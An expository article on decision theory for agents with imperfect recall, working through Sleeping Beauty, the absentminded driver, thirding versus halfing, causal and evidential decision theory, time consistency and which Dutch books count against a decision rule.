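# Dutch books and time consistency for agents that forget: how to test and classify decision rules

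## Agents that forget, and the choices they face

In decision theory, an agent has imperfect recall when it loses information it once had, such as what it did or saw earlier. Most formal models of choice assume perfect recall, which is convenient because the plan that looks best at the start will still look best at every later step. An agent that forgets may lose this guarantee. It may face the same choice several times without knowing which occasion it is on, and it then has to form some view about that before it can choose. Philosophers and economists disagree about how it should form that view and how it should then choose.

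The problem can arise without a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, mention an older interpretation by John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose many members share the same interests, act at different moments and follow one simple set of instructions. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, add cases from computing. A driving assistant that takes over when the human makes a bad error may have to judge how good the driver is, though privacy rules forbid it to store anything about her. A program may run in many copies, none of which can access what the others saw. It is clear what such agents will and will not remember, which is seldom true of a person.

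Much of the discussion turns on two short stories, one from philosophy and one from economics.

### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga, 2000) describes an experiment in which researchers put a volunteer, Beauty, to sleep and toss a fair coin. On Heads they wake her once, on Monday. On Tails they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, and she goes back to sleep. She knows all of this beforehand, and the wakings feel the same to her. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed Heads?

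One answer is 1/2. Beauty knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once. She learns nothing new when she wakes, so she has no reason to change her mind.

The other answer is 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, they would wake her about 500 times after Heads and about 1,000 times after Tails. Roughly a third of all wakings would be Heads wakings, and she cannot tell her present waking from the others.

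Elga argued for 1/3 without relying on frequencies. Beauty might be in any of three situations: Monday with Heads, Monday with Tails, or Tuesday with Tails. If she learns that the coin landed Tails, she should think Monday and Tuesday equally likely, because the two days feel exactly alike and the same facts about the world hold on both. Elga also noted that the researchers wake her on Monday however the coin lands, so they could just as well toss it after that waking. If they do, and she learns that it is Monday, her confidence in Heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and has not yet been tossed. Monday with Heads is therefore as likely as Monday with Tails. All three situations are then equally likely, so each has probability 1/3.

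Anyone who prefers 1/2 has to reject some part of this argument. If Beauty gives 1/2 to Heads and divides the rest evenly between the two Tails wakings, each of those gets 1/4. Learning that it is Monday rules out the Tuesday waking, and ordinary updating then raises Heads to 2/3, even though the coin may not have been tossed yet. David Lewis accepted this consequence in a 2001 reply to Elga, and his position is called single halfing. Double halfers find the consequence incredible. They keep Heads at 1/2 before and after Beauty learns the day, so they have to give up ordinary updating in at least this case.

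The answer 1/3 is also awkward, because Beauty's confidence in Heads drops from 1/2 to 1/3 although she has learned nothing about the world that she did not know on Sunday. The drug cannot explain the drop, because on Monday morning she has not yet received it. Elga accepted this oddity and attributed it to a change in what is relevant for her. On Sunday, the current time has no bearing for her on how the coin lands, but when she wakes it does, because if today is Tuesday the coin certainly landed Tails.

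Beauty lacks a self-locating belief, which is a belief about which day, copy or decision point one is at, as distinct from a belief about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with John Perry's standard example. Perry follows a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realises that he is that shopper. He knew all along that someone was making a mess, but not that it was him. Such beliefs also cause problems for conditionalization, the usual rule for updating beliefs, because under that rule a proposition that becomes certain stays certain. A professor who is certain at half past eleven that it is not yet noon needs to lose that certainty in time for her noon meeting. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers now generally agree that the rule needs some amendment or supplement,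 but several amendments compete. The dispute over Beauty is partly about which to adopt.

### The absentminded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's story has no coin in it. A man sits in a bar late at night and plans his drive home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit. The payoffs are:

| What the driver does | Where he ends up | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves at the first exit | A disastrous area | 0 |
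| Leaves at the second exit | Home | 4 |
| Drives past both exits | A motel at the end of the highway | 1 |

He cannot turn back. The two exits look the same, and when he comes to one he cannot remember whether he has already passed another. He knows this while he sits in the bar.

If he resolves to leave at an exit, he leaves at the first and gets 0. If he resolves to drive on, he gets 1. To get home, he would have to drive past the first exit and leave at the second, but he can't tell which exit he is at. Beauty is unsure of her place partly because of a coin that others tossed, whereas the driver's chance of being at the second exit depends on what he does, because he gets there only by driving past the first.

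### Decision trees, information sets and plans

Both stories can be drawn as decision trees. A decision tree starts from a single point, and each branching point is either a choice by the agent or a chance event with fixed probabilities. Each path ends in a payoff. The driver's tree has two decision points, one after the other, and three endings. Beauty's tree begins with the coin toss, and the Heads branch has one waking while the Tails branch has two in a row. Elga asked only for a degree of belief, so his version has no payoffs. It becomes a decision problem only when Beauty is given a choice at each waking, such as whether to accept a bet.

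An information set is a group of decision points that the agent cannot tell apart when it is at one of them. The same actions must be available at every point in the group, since otherwise the agent could tell the points apart by its options. The driver's two exits form one information set, and so do Beauty's three wakings. The agent knows the whole tree but not where it is in it. Piccione and Rubinstein also rule out outside memory aids, so the driver may not tie a knot in his handkerchief to record that he has passed an exit.

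An agent can have an information set with several decision points without having forgotten anything. A person who calls a coin hidden under a cup also has two indistinguishable decision points, one for each way the coin may lie, but she never knew how it lay. To separate the two cases, Piccione and Rubinstein list, for each decision point, the information sets the agent has passed through on the way there and the actions it took. The agent has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same list. The caller has perfect recall because both of her lists contain only the present choice. The driver does not, because his list at the second exit contains an earlier exit and the act of driving past it, while his list at the first exit contains neither.

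Forgetting can take a milder form. Suppose an agent sees how a coin lands, decides whether to stop or go on, and has forgotten the result by the time it makes a last choice. No course of events takes this agent through the same information set twice. But at the earlier choice it knows something it will later forget, and it may wish it could settle the later choice then. The caller with the cup is never in that position. The driver and Beauty have the more severe form, absentmindedness, in which a single course of events passes through the same information set more than once.

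A plan, or behaviour strategy, assigns to each information set either an action or a probability for each action available there, so it must treat the first and second exits the same way. The ex ante value of a plan is its expected payoff, judged before anything has happened. It is the sum of each ending's payoff multiplied by the probability that the plan leads to that ending.

Probabilities in a plan can be worth having. Suppose the driver tosses a coin at every exit he comes to and leaves on heads. He leaves at the first exit with probability 1/2, reaches home with probability 1/4 and ends at the motel with probability 1/4. The ex ante value is

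1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 1 = 1.25,

which beats the 1 he gets by always driving on. (Whether some other probability does better still, and whether he would stick to it at the exit, are the harder questions about this road.) The fresh toss at each exit matters. If he tossed one coin in the bar to choose between "always leave" and "always drive on", he would merely average 0 and 1.

An agent with perfect recall never gains by randomising. As long as each course of events meets an information set at most once, the plan's value is a weighted average of what the different actions there would bring, with the plan's probabilities as the weights. No average exceeds its largest term, so the agent does at least as well by always taking the best action. The argument fails for absentminded agents because the same probability then enters a single course of events twice, once for driving on and once for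 leaving. Piccione and Rubinstein, who credit the result to Isbell, prove that only absentmindedness, not the milder kind of forgetting, can make a randomised plan strictly better than every plan that doesn't randomise. Tewolde and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to try out recommendations on many phones that cannot communicate during the day. If every phone followed one fixed instruction, all users would see the same thing and the company would learn very little, so it would rather have each phone pick at random.

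### Causal and evidential decision theory

To decide what to do, an agent needs a way to value its acts as well as a belief about where it is. The two main proposals differ over what to credit to an act.

A householder is deciding during a drought whether to water her garden. A green garden is worth 1 to her. If most of the town waters, the reservoir will run low and the cuts in supply will leave her worse off by 10. Her own watering makes no measurable difference to the reservoir. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she values an act by what it causes here and now, holding everything else fixed. Whatever the neighbours do, watering leaves her better off by 1, so she waters.

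Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she values an act by what she would expect if she learned that she was going to do it. Her neighbours are much like her and face the same choice, so she might put the chance of cuts at 70 per cent if she learned that she was going to water, and at 40 per cent if she learned that she was not. Watering then has a value of 1 − 7 = −6, and not watering has a value of −4. She therefore doesn't water, even though she knows that this won't fill the reservoir.

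An absentminded agent's like-minded neighbours are the agent itself on other occasions, when it has the same information and decides in the same way. At an exit, a driver who follows CDT asks what would happen if he left here but followed his plan at every other exit. A driver who follows EDT asks what would happen if he left here and at every exit that looks like this one. Both drivers hold fixed what they do at other information sets, where they would know they faced a different choice.

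Philosophers usually use Newcomb's problem to contrast CDT and EDT. A predictor has put a million dollars into a closed box only if it foresaw that the chooser would take that box alone. The chooser may also take a second box, which contains a small sum. CDT favours taking both boxes, and EDT favours taking only the closed one. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, point out that the chooser should perhaps give some probability to being a simulation that the predictor runs to make its forecast. If she does, her choice might cause the predictor to fill the box, and CDT may then favour taking only the closed box. Because a change in self-locating belief can reverse what the same decision theory recommends, it makes more sense to study pairs, each combining one decision theory with one way of forming self-locating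 beliefs, than to assess either part alone.

### Dutch books

One old way to find fault with an agent's beliefs is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a man thinks rain tomorrow is 60 per cent likely and a dry day is also 60 per cent likely. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. He spends $1.20 on the two tickets and exactly one pays out, so he loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used arguments of this kind to defend the view that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability.

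A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together lose money whatever happens, though declining them all would have cost nothing. The last condition is needed because an agent that would have lost the money anyway has made no mistake by losing it. An agent that forgets may be offered the bets at different wakings and have to judge each one without knowing whether it has already accepted another.

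### From game theory to philosophy, and two tests

The game theorist Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and for decades most game theorists studied only perfect recall. Piccione and Rubinstein returned to imperfect recall in 1997. They showed that the driver can have reason to abandon his best plan on reaching an exit, even though his preferences have not changed and he always knew he would get there. They also described two ways of forming beliefs at an information set and declined to say which was right. One of their examples was essentially the Sleeping Beauty problem, though they did not call it that. Philosophers arrived at the problem separately. Arnold Zuboff had devised cases of this type in unpublished work, Robert Stalnaker learned of them there and named the problem, and Elga's 2000 paper made it famous.

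Elga's argument did not use bets, but Christopher Hitchcock soon constructed a Dutch book against a Beauty who answers 1/2. Rachael Briggs, extending an idea of Frank Arntzenius, replied that it works only if she also follows causal decision theory (CDT). *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) recounts this history and gives a new defence of 1/2. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) proves that a Beauty who answers 1/3 and follows CDT is safe from certain types of Dutch book. The proof assumes, among other things, that her bets affect neither her later wakings nor the outcomes of her other bets.

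These two literatures supply two tests for a pairing. Philosophers check whether an agent with the pairing would accept, bet by bet across its wakings, a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Economists check for time consistency, which depends on whether the pairing gives the agent a reason to depart from a plan at any information set the plan reaches. A pairing is weakly time consistent if it never gives the agent a reason to depart from a plan with the highest ex ante value. It is strongly time consistent if, in addition, it gives the agent a reason to depart from every other plan at some information set that plan reaches.

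## Stating a decision rule: forming beliefs and valuing acts

To test a pairing, we have to write it as a calculation. The calculation takes a decision tree, the agent's plan, its current information set and an act it is considering, and returns the expected payoff of that act. If some act has a higher expected payoff than the act the plan prescribes, the pairing gives the agent a reason to depart from the plan. A plan is an equilibrium of the pairing if the agent has no such reason at any information set the plan reaches.

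The plan has to be an input because it affects where the agent is likely to be, as it does for the absentminded driver. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore derive the agent's beliefs from whichever plan the agent is assessing.

### A game with two information sets

Tewolde and colleagues use a small game that is convenient for working through the formulas. The agent first chooses L, C or R. If it chooses L, it reaches a second decision point with the same three actions. It can't tell the two points apart, so they form the first information set. Choosing R at either point takes the agent to the second information set, where it chooses X or Y without remembering whether it chose R immediately or after L.

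Only two courses of events pay anything. L followed by R and then X pays 5, and R followed by Y pays 1. The ex ante value of a plan is therefore

5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y),

where each P is the probability that the plan gives to that action. The best plan chooses L or R with probability 1/2 each and then always X, which is worth 5 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/4. The plan "R, then X" is worth nothing, and so is "L, then X", because an agent that always chooses L does so twice and never gets to X.

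### Beliefs about where one is

Thirding assigns a probability to each decision point (node) in the information set:

probability of being at a node = probability of reaching that node ÷ expected number of visits to the information set.

The probability of reaching a node is the product of the probabilities of all the actions and chance events on the way to it. The expected number of visits to the set is the sum of these probabilities over its nodes. Under the best plan in the game, the agent is certain to reach the first node and reaches the second with probability 1/2, so it expects 1.5 visits. Thirding divides each node's probability by this total, which gives a probability of 1 ÷ 1.5 = 2/3 of being at the first node and 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3 of being at the second.

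Piccione and Rubinstein motivate the formula by long-run frequency. If the agent played the game repeatedly with the same plan, two thirds of its visits to the information set would be visits to the first node. The formula resembles Bayes' rule, but they warn that only the notation is similar. Its denominator is a count and can exceed 1, unlike the denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the probability of an event.

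Double halfing assigns probabilities to whole courses of events:

probability of a course of events = its probability under the plan ÷ probability of reaching the information set at all.

The formula applies to courses that pass through the information set at least once, and all others get probability zero. This is ordinary conditionalization on the fact that the agent reaches the information set at some point. Under the best plan in the game, three courses are possible: R then X with probability 1/2, L then L with probability 1/4, and L then R then X with probability 1/4. All three pass through the first information set, so double halfing leaves their probabilities unchanged. Thirding multiplies each course's probability by the number of times the course visits the information set, which is one for R then X and two for each of the others. After normalizing, each course has probability 1/3.

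Double halfing doesn't assign probabilities to nodes, so it needs a supplement whenever the agent needs those probabilities. The usual supplement splits a course's probability evenly among its visits, which in this example puts the agent at the first node with probability 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, finds the general principle behind the even split more problematic than it looks. For example, it cannot apply to a world with countably many indistinguishable positions, if there are infinitely many of them, unless one gives up the standard assumption that probabilities add up over infinite lists.

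Single halfing starts from the same even split but then updates by conditionalization on everything the agent learns, including what it learns about its own position. A formula that Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, gives for one version of halfing captures this. Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from all the wakings in the actual world. A course of events then gets a weight of

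its prior probability × wakings in it with the present information ÷ all wakings in it,

and dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns them into probabilities.

Beauty reaches each of her three nodes with probability 1/2, so the expected number of visits is 1.5. When she wakes without knowing the day, thirding gives each node 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1/3. Double halfing leaves the probability of Heads at 1/2, because she is certain to wake at least once. Single halfing does too, because every waking in either course has the present information, so the fraction in its formula is 1.

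If she then learns that it is Monday, her information set shrinks to the two Monday nodes. She now expects exactly one visit to this set, so thirding gives Heads a probability of 0.5 ÷ 1 = 1/2. Heads and Tails both still include a Monday waking, so double halfing keeps Heads at 1/2. Under single halfing, Heads has a weight of 1/2 × 1/1 = 1/2, while Tails has a weight of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because only one of its two wakings is on Monday. Normalizing these weights raises the probability of Heads to 2/3.

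| | Monday, Heads | Monday, Tails | Tuesday, Tails | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Double halfing, with an even split | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Single halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 |

Briggs explains how a double halfer can ignore the news about the day without being arbitrary. Briggs divides Beauty's state of belief into a set of probabilities for what the world is like, which Beauty updates by conditionalization, and a count, for each possible world, of the positions in it that she might occupy. On learning that it is Monday, Beauty strikes out one position in the Tails world but rules out no world, so her probabilities for the coin don't change. A thirder can keep the same two records, but she multiplies each world's probability by its count and rescales, so her probabilities for the coin change when the news reduces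 the Tails count from two to one.

Unlike the other rules, single halfing also requires someone to decide which moments count as "all wakings". If Beauty also counted Sunday evening as a moment she might have been at, her confidence in Heads would be 3/7 on waking and 3/5 on learning that it is Monday. Nick Bostrom calls such a set of moments a reference class, and the decision tree doesn't determine it.

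Despite the name, a double halfer does not always answer 1/2. Conitzer discusses a variant by Michael Titelbaum in which a second fair coin decides whether Beauty sees red paper on Monday and blue on Tuesday, or the reverse. The two coins can land in four equally likely ways. If she wakes and sees red, she can rule out only Heads with blue on Monday. Double halfing keeps the other three equally likely, so her confidence in Heads is 1/3, the same as a thirder's. Single halfing also weights each of the three by her chance of seeing red on a given waking, which is 1 for Heads and 1/2 for each Tails case, so her confidence stays at 1/2. The 1/3 answer is uncomfortable for double halfers because the colour of the paper has nothing to do with the first coin.

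One might hope to choose between the formulas by their accuracy. A standard measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between a degree of belief and the truth, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false, so that lower scores are better. Suppose Beauty gives Heads a probability of q whenever she wakes. Her score is (1 − q)² at the single Heads waking and q² at each of the two Tails wakings. If she wants the lowest expected total over all wakings, she has to minimise

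1/2 × (1 − q)² + 1/2 × 2q²,

and the answer is q = 1/3. If she wants the lowest expected average per waking within each world, the 2 drops out and the answer is q = 1/2. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't settle the matter. Briggs argues that causal decision theorists should care about the total, because being accurate at one waking does not cause accuracy at another. Evidential decision theorists should care about the average, she argues, because accuracy at one waking is evidence of equal accuracy at all the others, and a total would count worlds with many wakings too heavily.

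### Valuing an act

Under CDT, the agent changes its action at the present node only. With thirding, the value of an act is the sum, over all the nodes in the information set, of

probability of being at the node × expected payoff from taking the act there and following the plan afterwards.

Under EDT, it changes its action at every node of the information set and nowhere else. With double halfing, the value of an act is the sum, over all courses of events, of

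probability of the course under the changed plan, given that the agent reaches the information set × payoff of the course.

Suppose the agent follows the plan "R, then X" and considers L when it reaches the first information set. Under this plan it never reaches the second node, so it is certain that it is at the first. If it follows CDT, it expects L to take it to the second node, where it will follow its plan, choose R and then X, and collect 5. If it follows EDT, it expects that if it chooses L now, it will also choose L at the second node, which pays 0. Keeping to R also pays 0, so an agent following CDT prefers to switch to L, and one following EDT is indifferent.

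The value of 5 is four times the value of the best plan. To get 5, the agent would have to choose L at one node and R at another that it cannot distinguish from the first, and no plan can guarantee this. Tewolde and colleagues point out that a CDT deviation need not correspond to any plan the agent could have adopted beforehand.

The same calculation for the best plan, which mixes L and R equally and then chooses X, comes out differently. Thirding puts the agent at the first node with probability 2/3. If it chooses L there, it has an even chance of choosing R next and winning 5, so L is worth 2.5. At the second node L is worth nothing. R is worth nothing at the first node and 5 at the second. Under CDT with thirding,

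value of L = 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 5/3,

value of R = 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 5 = 5/3,

and C is worth 0. The agent has no reason to change the mixture. Under EDT with double halfing, the mixture is worth 5/4, while always choosing L, always choosing C and always choosing R are each worth 0. Again the agent has no reason to depart. But if it kept CDT and replaced thirding with double halfing and an even split, L would be worth 3/4 × 2.5 = 1.875 and R only 1/4 × 5 = 1.25, and it would prefer L.

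By these figures, CDT with thirding values the best plan at 5/3 on arrival, although the same plan was worth 5/4 beforehand and the agent was certain to arrive. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their commentators, report that Grove and Halpern noticed this effect in the driver's case and called it the expectation paradox. The driver would refuse to sell his place in the game at a price he had thought fair in the bar. This happens in the present game because thirding counts a course of events twice if it includes two visits, and the only winning course includes two. With double halfing and an even split, the expectation on arrival is the same as it was beforehand.

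The pairings agree at the second information set. The agent visits this set at most once, so the expected number of visits equals the probability of reaching it, which is 3/4 under the best plan. Both belief rules therefore assign probability 2/3 to the agent having taken R straight away and 1/3 to its having taken R after L. X is worth 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 and Y is worth 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, whether the agent follows CDT or EDT. Tewolde and colleagues prove that CDT with thirding and EDT with double halfing have the same equilibria in every game without absentmindedness.

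### Choices the labels leave open

Two people may both say that they follow EDT with thirding and still calculate differently, because the labels don't fix every step.

An agent's beliefs may or may not change with the act it is considering. Suppose the plan is "L, then X". The agent visits both nodes of the first information set, so thirding gives each a probability of 1/2. If the agent follows EDT and, when considering R, recalculates its beliefs as though it always chose R, it is certain that it is at the first node and values R at 0. If it keeps the old probabilities, it has a 1/2 chance of being at the second node, where R leads to 5, so it values R at 2.5. But it can only be at the second node if it chose L earlier, which contradicts EDT's supposition that it always chooses R. Tewolde and colleagues avoid this conflict by computing EDT's probabilities from the changed plan. Under CDT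 the agent supposes only that it acts differently here, so it can keep the beliefs from the original plan.

An agent might also take a view between CDT and EDT, supposing that its choice holds now and on all later visits, while what it did on earlier visits stays fixed. It agrees with EDT that changing from R to L in the plan "R, then X" is worth nothing, because it expects to choose L again. It agrees with CDT that changing from L to R in the plan "L, then X" is worth 2.5, because it may already have chosen L once. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry objected that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is. In their reply, Piccione and Rubinstein declined to rule out the intermediate view. They found the objectors' position puzzling too, because it treats a change of mind as a single event with no bearing on later behaviour, even though the agent will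 later face identical circumstances.

A rule must also specify whether the agent may consider mixed actions, which choose at random among pure actions with set probabilities. Under CDT this hardly affects the search for better acts, because the value of a mixture is a weighted average of the values of its pure actions. Under EDT a mixture can beat every pure action. Tewolde and colleagues show this with the plan "C, then X". Replacing C with either L or R throughout the information set yields nothing, but replacing it with an equal mixture of the two yields 5/4. An EDT agent will therefore stay with C unless it also considers mixtures.

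However, CDT needs randomised plans among those it assesses. If the agent had to choose between L and R without randomising, and always chose X afterwards, CDT with thirding would give it a reason to change from R to L (a gain of 5) and from L to R (a gain of 2.5), so it could not settle on either. Cooper and colleagues allow randomised plans partly because this form of CDT works poorly without them. Piccione and Rubinstein are less willing to assume that the agent can randomise. They hold that rational choice can be defined only relative to a given set of alternatives, which need not include a random device.

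Finally, a rule must specify whether an act is evidence about choices the agent makes with different information. The EDT formula above assumes it is not, since it holds the plan fixed at every other information set. This assumption is easy to accept here because choosing between L, C and R has little in common with choosing between X and Y. Conitzer argues that it is hard to accept when the agent faces practically the same choice in rooms of different colours.

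### The same bet at every waking

The pairings are easiest to compare when the agent has the same information and is offered the same bet at every waking. Suppose a possible world has prior probability p and contains n wakings, and the bet pays x at each waking in that world (x is negative if the bet loses there). The agent accepts if the sum, over all possible worlds, of p × x × a factor is positive, where the factor depends on n and the pairing.

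A halfer who follows CDT uses a factor of 1, because she leaves the world's probability at p and counts only the present bet. Bets she may have accepted at other wakings don't affect her choice, since they add the same amount to her winnings whether she accepts or refuses now. A thirder who follows CDT also counts only the present bet, but she multiplies the world's probability by n.

A halfer who follows EDT multiplies the payoff by n instead of the probability, because she expects to accept at all n wakings if she accepts at this one. Her factor is also n, so she accepts exactly the same bets as the thirder who follows CDT. According to Conitzer, that thirder would see the evidential halfer as making two mistakes that cancel out, counting one act several times and failing to give extra probability to worlds with more wakings. A thirder who follows EDT multiplies both the probability and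 the payoff by n, so her factor is n squared.

Thirders also divide by the expected number of wakings to make their probabilities sum to 1. Dividing the whole sum by a positive number never changes its sign, so the factors below leave this step out. Single and double halfers share a row because their beliefs differ only when some wakings come with different information.

Briggs makes three assumptions in these calculations. First, the agent is certain to bet the same way at all indistinguishable wakings, which is plausible because it has the same beliefs, desires and decision procedure at each. Second, the agent learns nothing about the coin from accepting a bet. Third, accepting a bet causes no gain or loss beyond the stated payoff.

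The last column applies the factors to Sleeping Beauty, where n is 1 for Heads and 2 for Tails. It gives the loss on Heads at which she is indifferent to a bet that wins her $1 at each Tails waking.

| Pairing | Factor for a world with n wakings | Break-even loss on Heads |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with halfing | 1 | $1 |
| CDT with thirding | n | $2 |
| EDT with halfing | n | $2 |
| EDT with thirding | n² | $4 |

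## Which sure losses count against a rule

A bookmaker who knows enough can guarantee a profit from almost anyone. Suppose he knows whether it will rain tomorrow and sells a $5 ticket that pays $10 if it wins. If he knows it will be dry, he sells a ticket on rain, and if he knows it will rain, he sells a ticket on dry weather. A customer who thinks rain is as likely as not will consider either ticket fair and will always lose $5. Briggs uses this example to show that a sure loss may reveal ignorance rather than incoherence. The customer's beliefs about the weather are coherent, but he doesn't know how the bookmaker chooses the tickets. If he did, he wouldn't buy one.

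A sure loss counts against a decision rule only if the agent would still accept the bets after someone explained the whole scheme to it. When the agent forgets, it is easy to design bets that accidentally fail this requirement.

### A book that depends on a misunderstanding

Suppose Beauty is a thirder. On Sunday a bookmaker sells her a ticket on Heads that costs 15 and pays 30. She thinks Heads has probability 1/2, so the price is fair. After she wakes on Monday, he sells her a ticket on Tails that costs 20 and pays 30. She now gives Tails 2/3, so this price is fair too. (If he takes a penny off each price, she will positively want both tickets.)

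| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's ticket on Heads | +15 | −15 |
| Monday's ticket on Tails | −20 | +10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Briggs credits this book to Joseph Halpern and the objection that defeats it to Christopher Hitchcock. Hitchcock asked what the bookmaker does on Tuesday. If he comes every time Beauty wakes, she buys two tickets on Tails when the coin lands Tails, for a total of −15 + 10 + 10 = +5. She then loses 5 on Heads and wins 5 on Tails, which is an ordinary gamble. If he comes only on Monday, and she knows this, she learns from his arrival that it is Monday. Her probability for Tails drops to 1/2, so the ticket is worth 15 to her and she won't pay 20 for it.

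The Dutch book works only if Beauty expects the bookie at every waking and he then stays away on Tuesday. Her loss comes from a false belief about his habits, so it does not count against thirding.

### Conditions for a fair test

The usual remedy is to require that the bookmaker know nothing the agent doesn't know. In his Dutch book against halfers, Hitchcock met this requirement by having the bookmaker sleep and wake on the same schedule as Beauty. The bookmaker can't tell Monday from Tuesday either, so he has to offer the same bet at each waking.

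But it isn't enough to keep the bookmaker ignorant. Briggs points out that the bookmaker could mislead the agent without meaning to, for instance if a nurse who knows the day lets him into the room only on Mondays. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry*, describes a case in which both parties are equally ignorant. After a fair coin toss, a bookmaker offers you an even-money bet on Heads. The money is real if the coin landed Tails, but if it landed Heads, someone has swapped your notes and his for forgeries that neither of you can detect. You should refuse the bet, because you can lose real money but can win only forgeries. Yet you have no reason to change your view that Heads has probability 1/2.

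The condition therefore has to cover the whole process that produces the offers, including nurses and forgers. That process may not use information the agent lacks when it receives the offer, so the agent must get the same bet whenever it has the same information. The offers may still vary with anything the agent can see. Conitzer, for example, lets a bookmaker offer Beauty a bet when she wakes in a white or black room and none when she wakes in a grey one, since she can see the colour. The bookmaker may even come only on Monday, provided that he announces the day. But he may not adjust Tuesday's offer to the answer she gave on Monday, because she has forgotten it.

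Under these conditions the agent may know the bookmaker's full strategy. The agent learns nothing new from an offer that depends only on information it already has, so the bookmaker gains nothing by keeping the strategy secret.

Bradley thinks Beauty's bets resemble the forged ones even when the bookmaker wakes whenever she does. There is a second waking bet only on Tails, so a waking bet on Heads is worse than her degree of belief suggests. But in the forgery case the agent gets a real bet in one situation and a worthless one in another that it can't distinguish from the first. Beauty gets the same real bet at all three possible wakings, and only the number of wakings depends on the coin. A decision rule ought to be able to handle that, because it is part of her predicament. Bradley is still right that a sure loss doesn't by itself show that her beliefs are at fault, because the book tests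 her beliefs and her decision rule together.

Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, refine the requirement about knowledge by asking whether the agent is in a position to know beforehand that the scheme will lose it money. Suppose a woman is staring at a coin that shows heads but hasn't updated her beliefs. The bookmaker may look at the coin too, because she has the evidence and has failed to use it. But it would prove little if he beat her by solving a problem too hard for her to compute. Her loss also doesn't count if a surgeon secretly tampers with her brain overnight and a bookmaker profits from the change.

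### Foreseeing a loss and taking it anyway

The bets in these books are made at different times, and philosophers disagree about whether a loss from such bets shows that anyone was irrational. Those who think it does rely on a Dutch book argument for conditionalization, which Briggs traces to David Lewis and Paul Teller.

A woman thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. She also thinks that if it rains, a horse called Comet has an 80 per cent chance of winning tomorrow's race. If she followed conditionalization, she would keep to 80 per cent once she learned of the rain, but she habitually drops to 60. Today she pays $80 for a ticket worth $100 if Comet wins, with a refund if it doesn't rain. She also bets $10 at even odds that it will rain. If it rains, the bookmaker offers her $60 for the ticket before the race, which she then considers a fair price.

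She loses $10 whether or not it rains: on a dry day she loses $10 on the side bet, and on a wet day she loses $20 on the ticket but wins $10 on the side bet. The bookmaker uses only her habits of belief, which she knows as well as he does. She could have calculated the loss today, yet she takes the bets. That is why many philosophers think there is something wrong with how she changes her mind.

David Christensen was not persuaded. According to Bradley, he argued that a bookmaker can also make a book against a husband and wife who disagree, by betting with each of them and keeping a margin, so that the couple lose money overall. Nobody thinks their disagreement is irrational, and Christensen saw no reason to demand more agreement between a person's beliefs today and her beliefs tomorrow. Bradley replies that the bookmaker at the races exploits more than a change of mind, because the woman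 treats rain as strong evidence for Comet today but as weak evidence when it arrives tomorrow. Briggs adds that people have to reason and plan over time, so a person's earlier and later selves ought to fit together better than two different people do. The comparison with a couple is weaker still for Beauty, because a single rule produces both her Sunday bet and her waking bets.

Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher raised a different objection, noted by Briggs, that an agent who sees such a book coming will refuse the first bet. The woman at the races can reason that a ticket she is going to sell for $60 isn't worth $80. But this reasoning works only because the last offer depends on her having bought the ticket. Suppose that on a wet day the bookmaker will offer her $60 for a promise to pay $100 if Comet wins, whether or not she bought the ticket. She knows she will accept, and refusing today's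 ticket won't prevent it. Today's ticket is then worth $80 to her again, so she buys it, and the three bets still cost her $10 in every case. Beauty's bookmaker can likewise offer his bet at every waking, whatever she did on Sunday.

### Doubting one's own future beliefs

Some sure losses fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, under which a person's confidence in a claim today should equal the average of the levels of confidence they may have in it later, weighted by how likely each is. A bookmaker can use a set of bets to guarantee a loss for someone who violates this principle, even though following it is sometimes a terrible idea.

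Christensen imagined a drug that makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose a woman thinks there is an even chance that someone will slip her the drug tonight. She gives herself a 1 per cent chance of being able to fly, whether or not she is drugged. Today a bookmaker pays her $1 for a promise to pay him $100 if she can fly. The promise is void, and the $1 returned, unless she comes to believe that she can. She also takes an even bet that wins her $49 if she comes to believe it and costs her $49 if she doesn't. If she comes to believe it, she pays him $99 to cancel the promise. She loses $49 either way. To satisfy Reflection she would have to raise her confidence today to about 50 per cent, which would be absurd.

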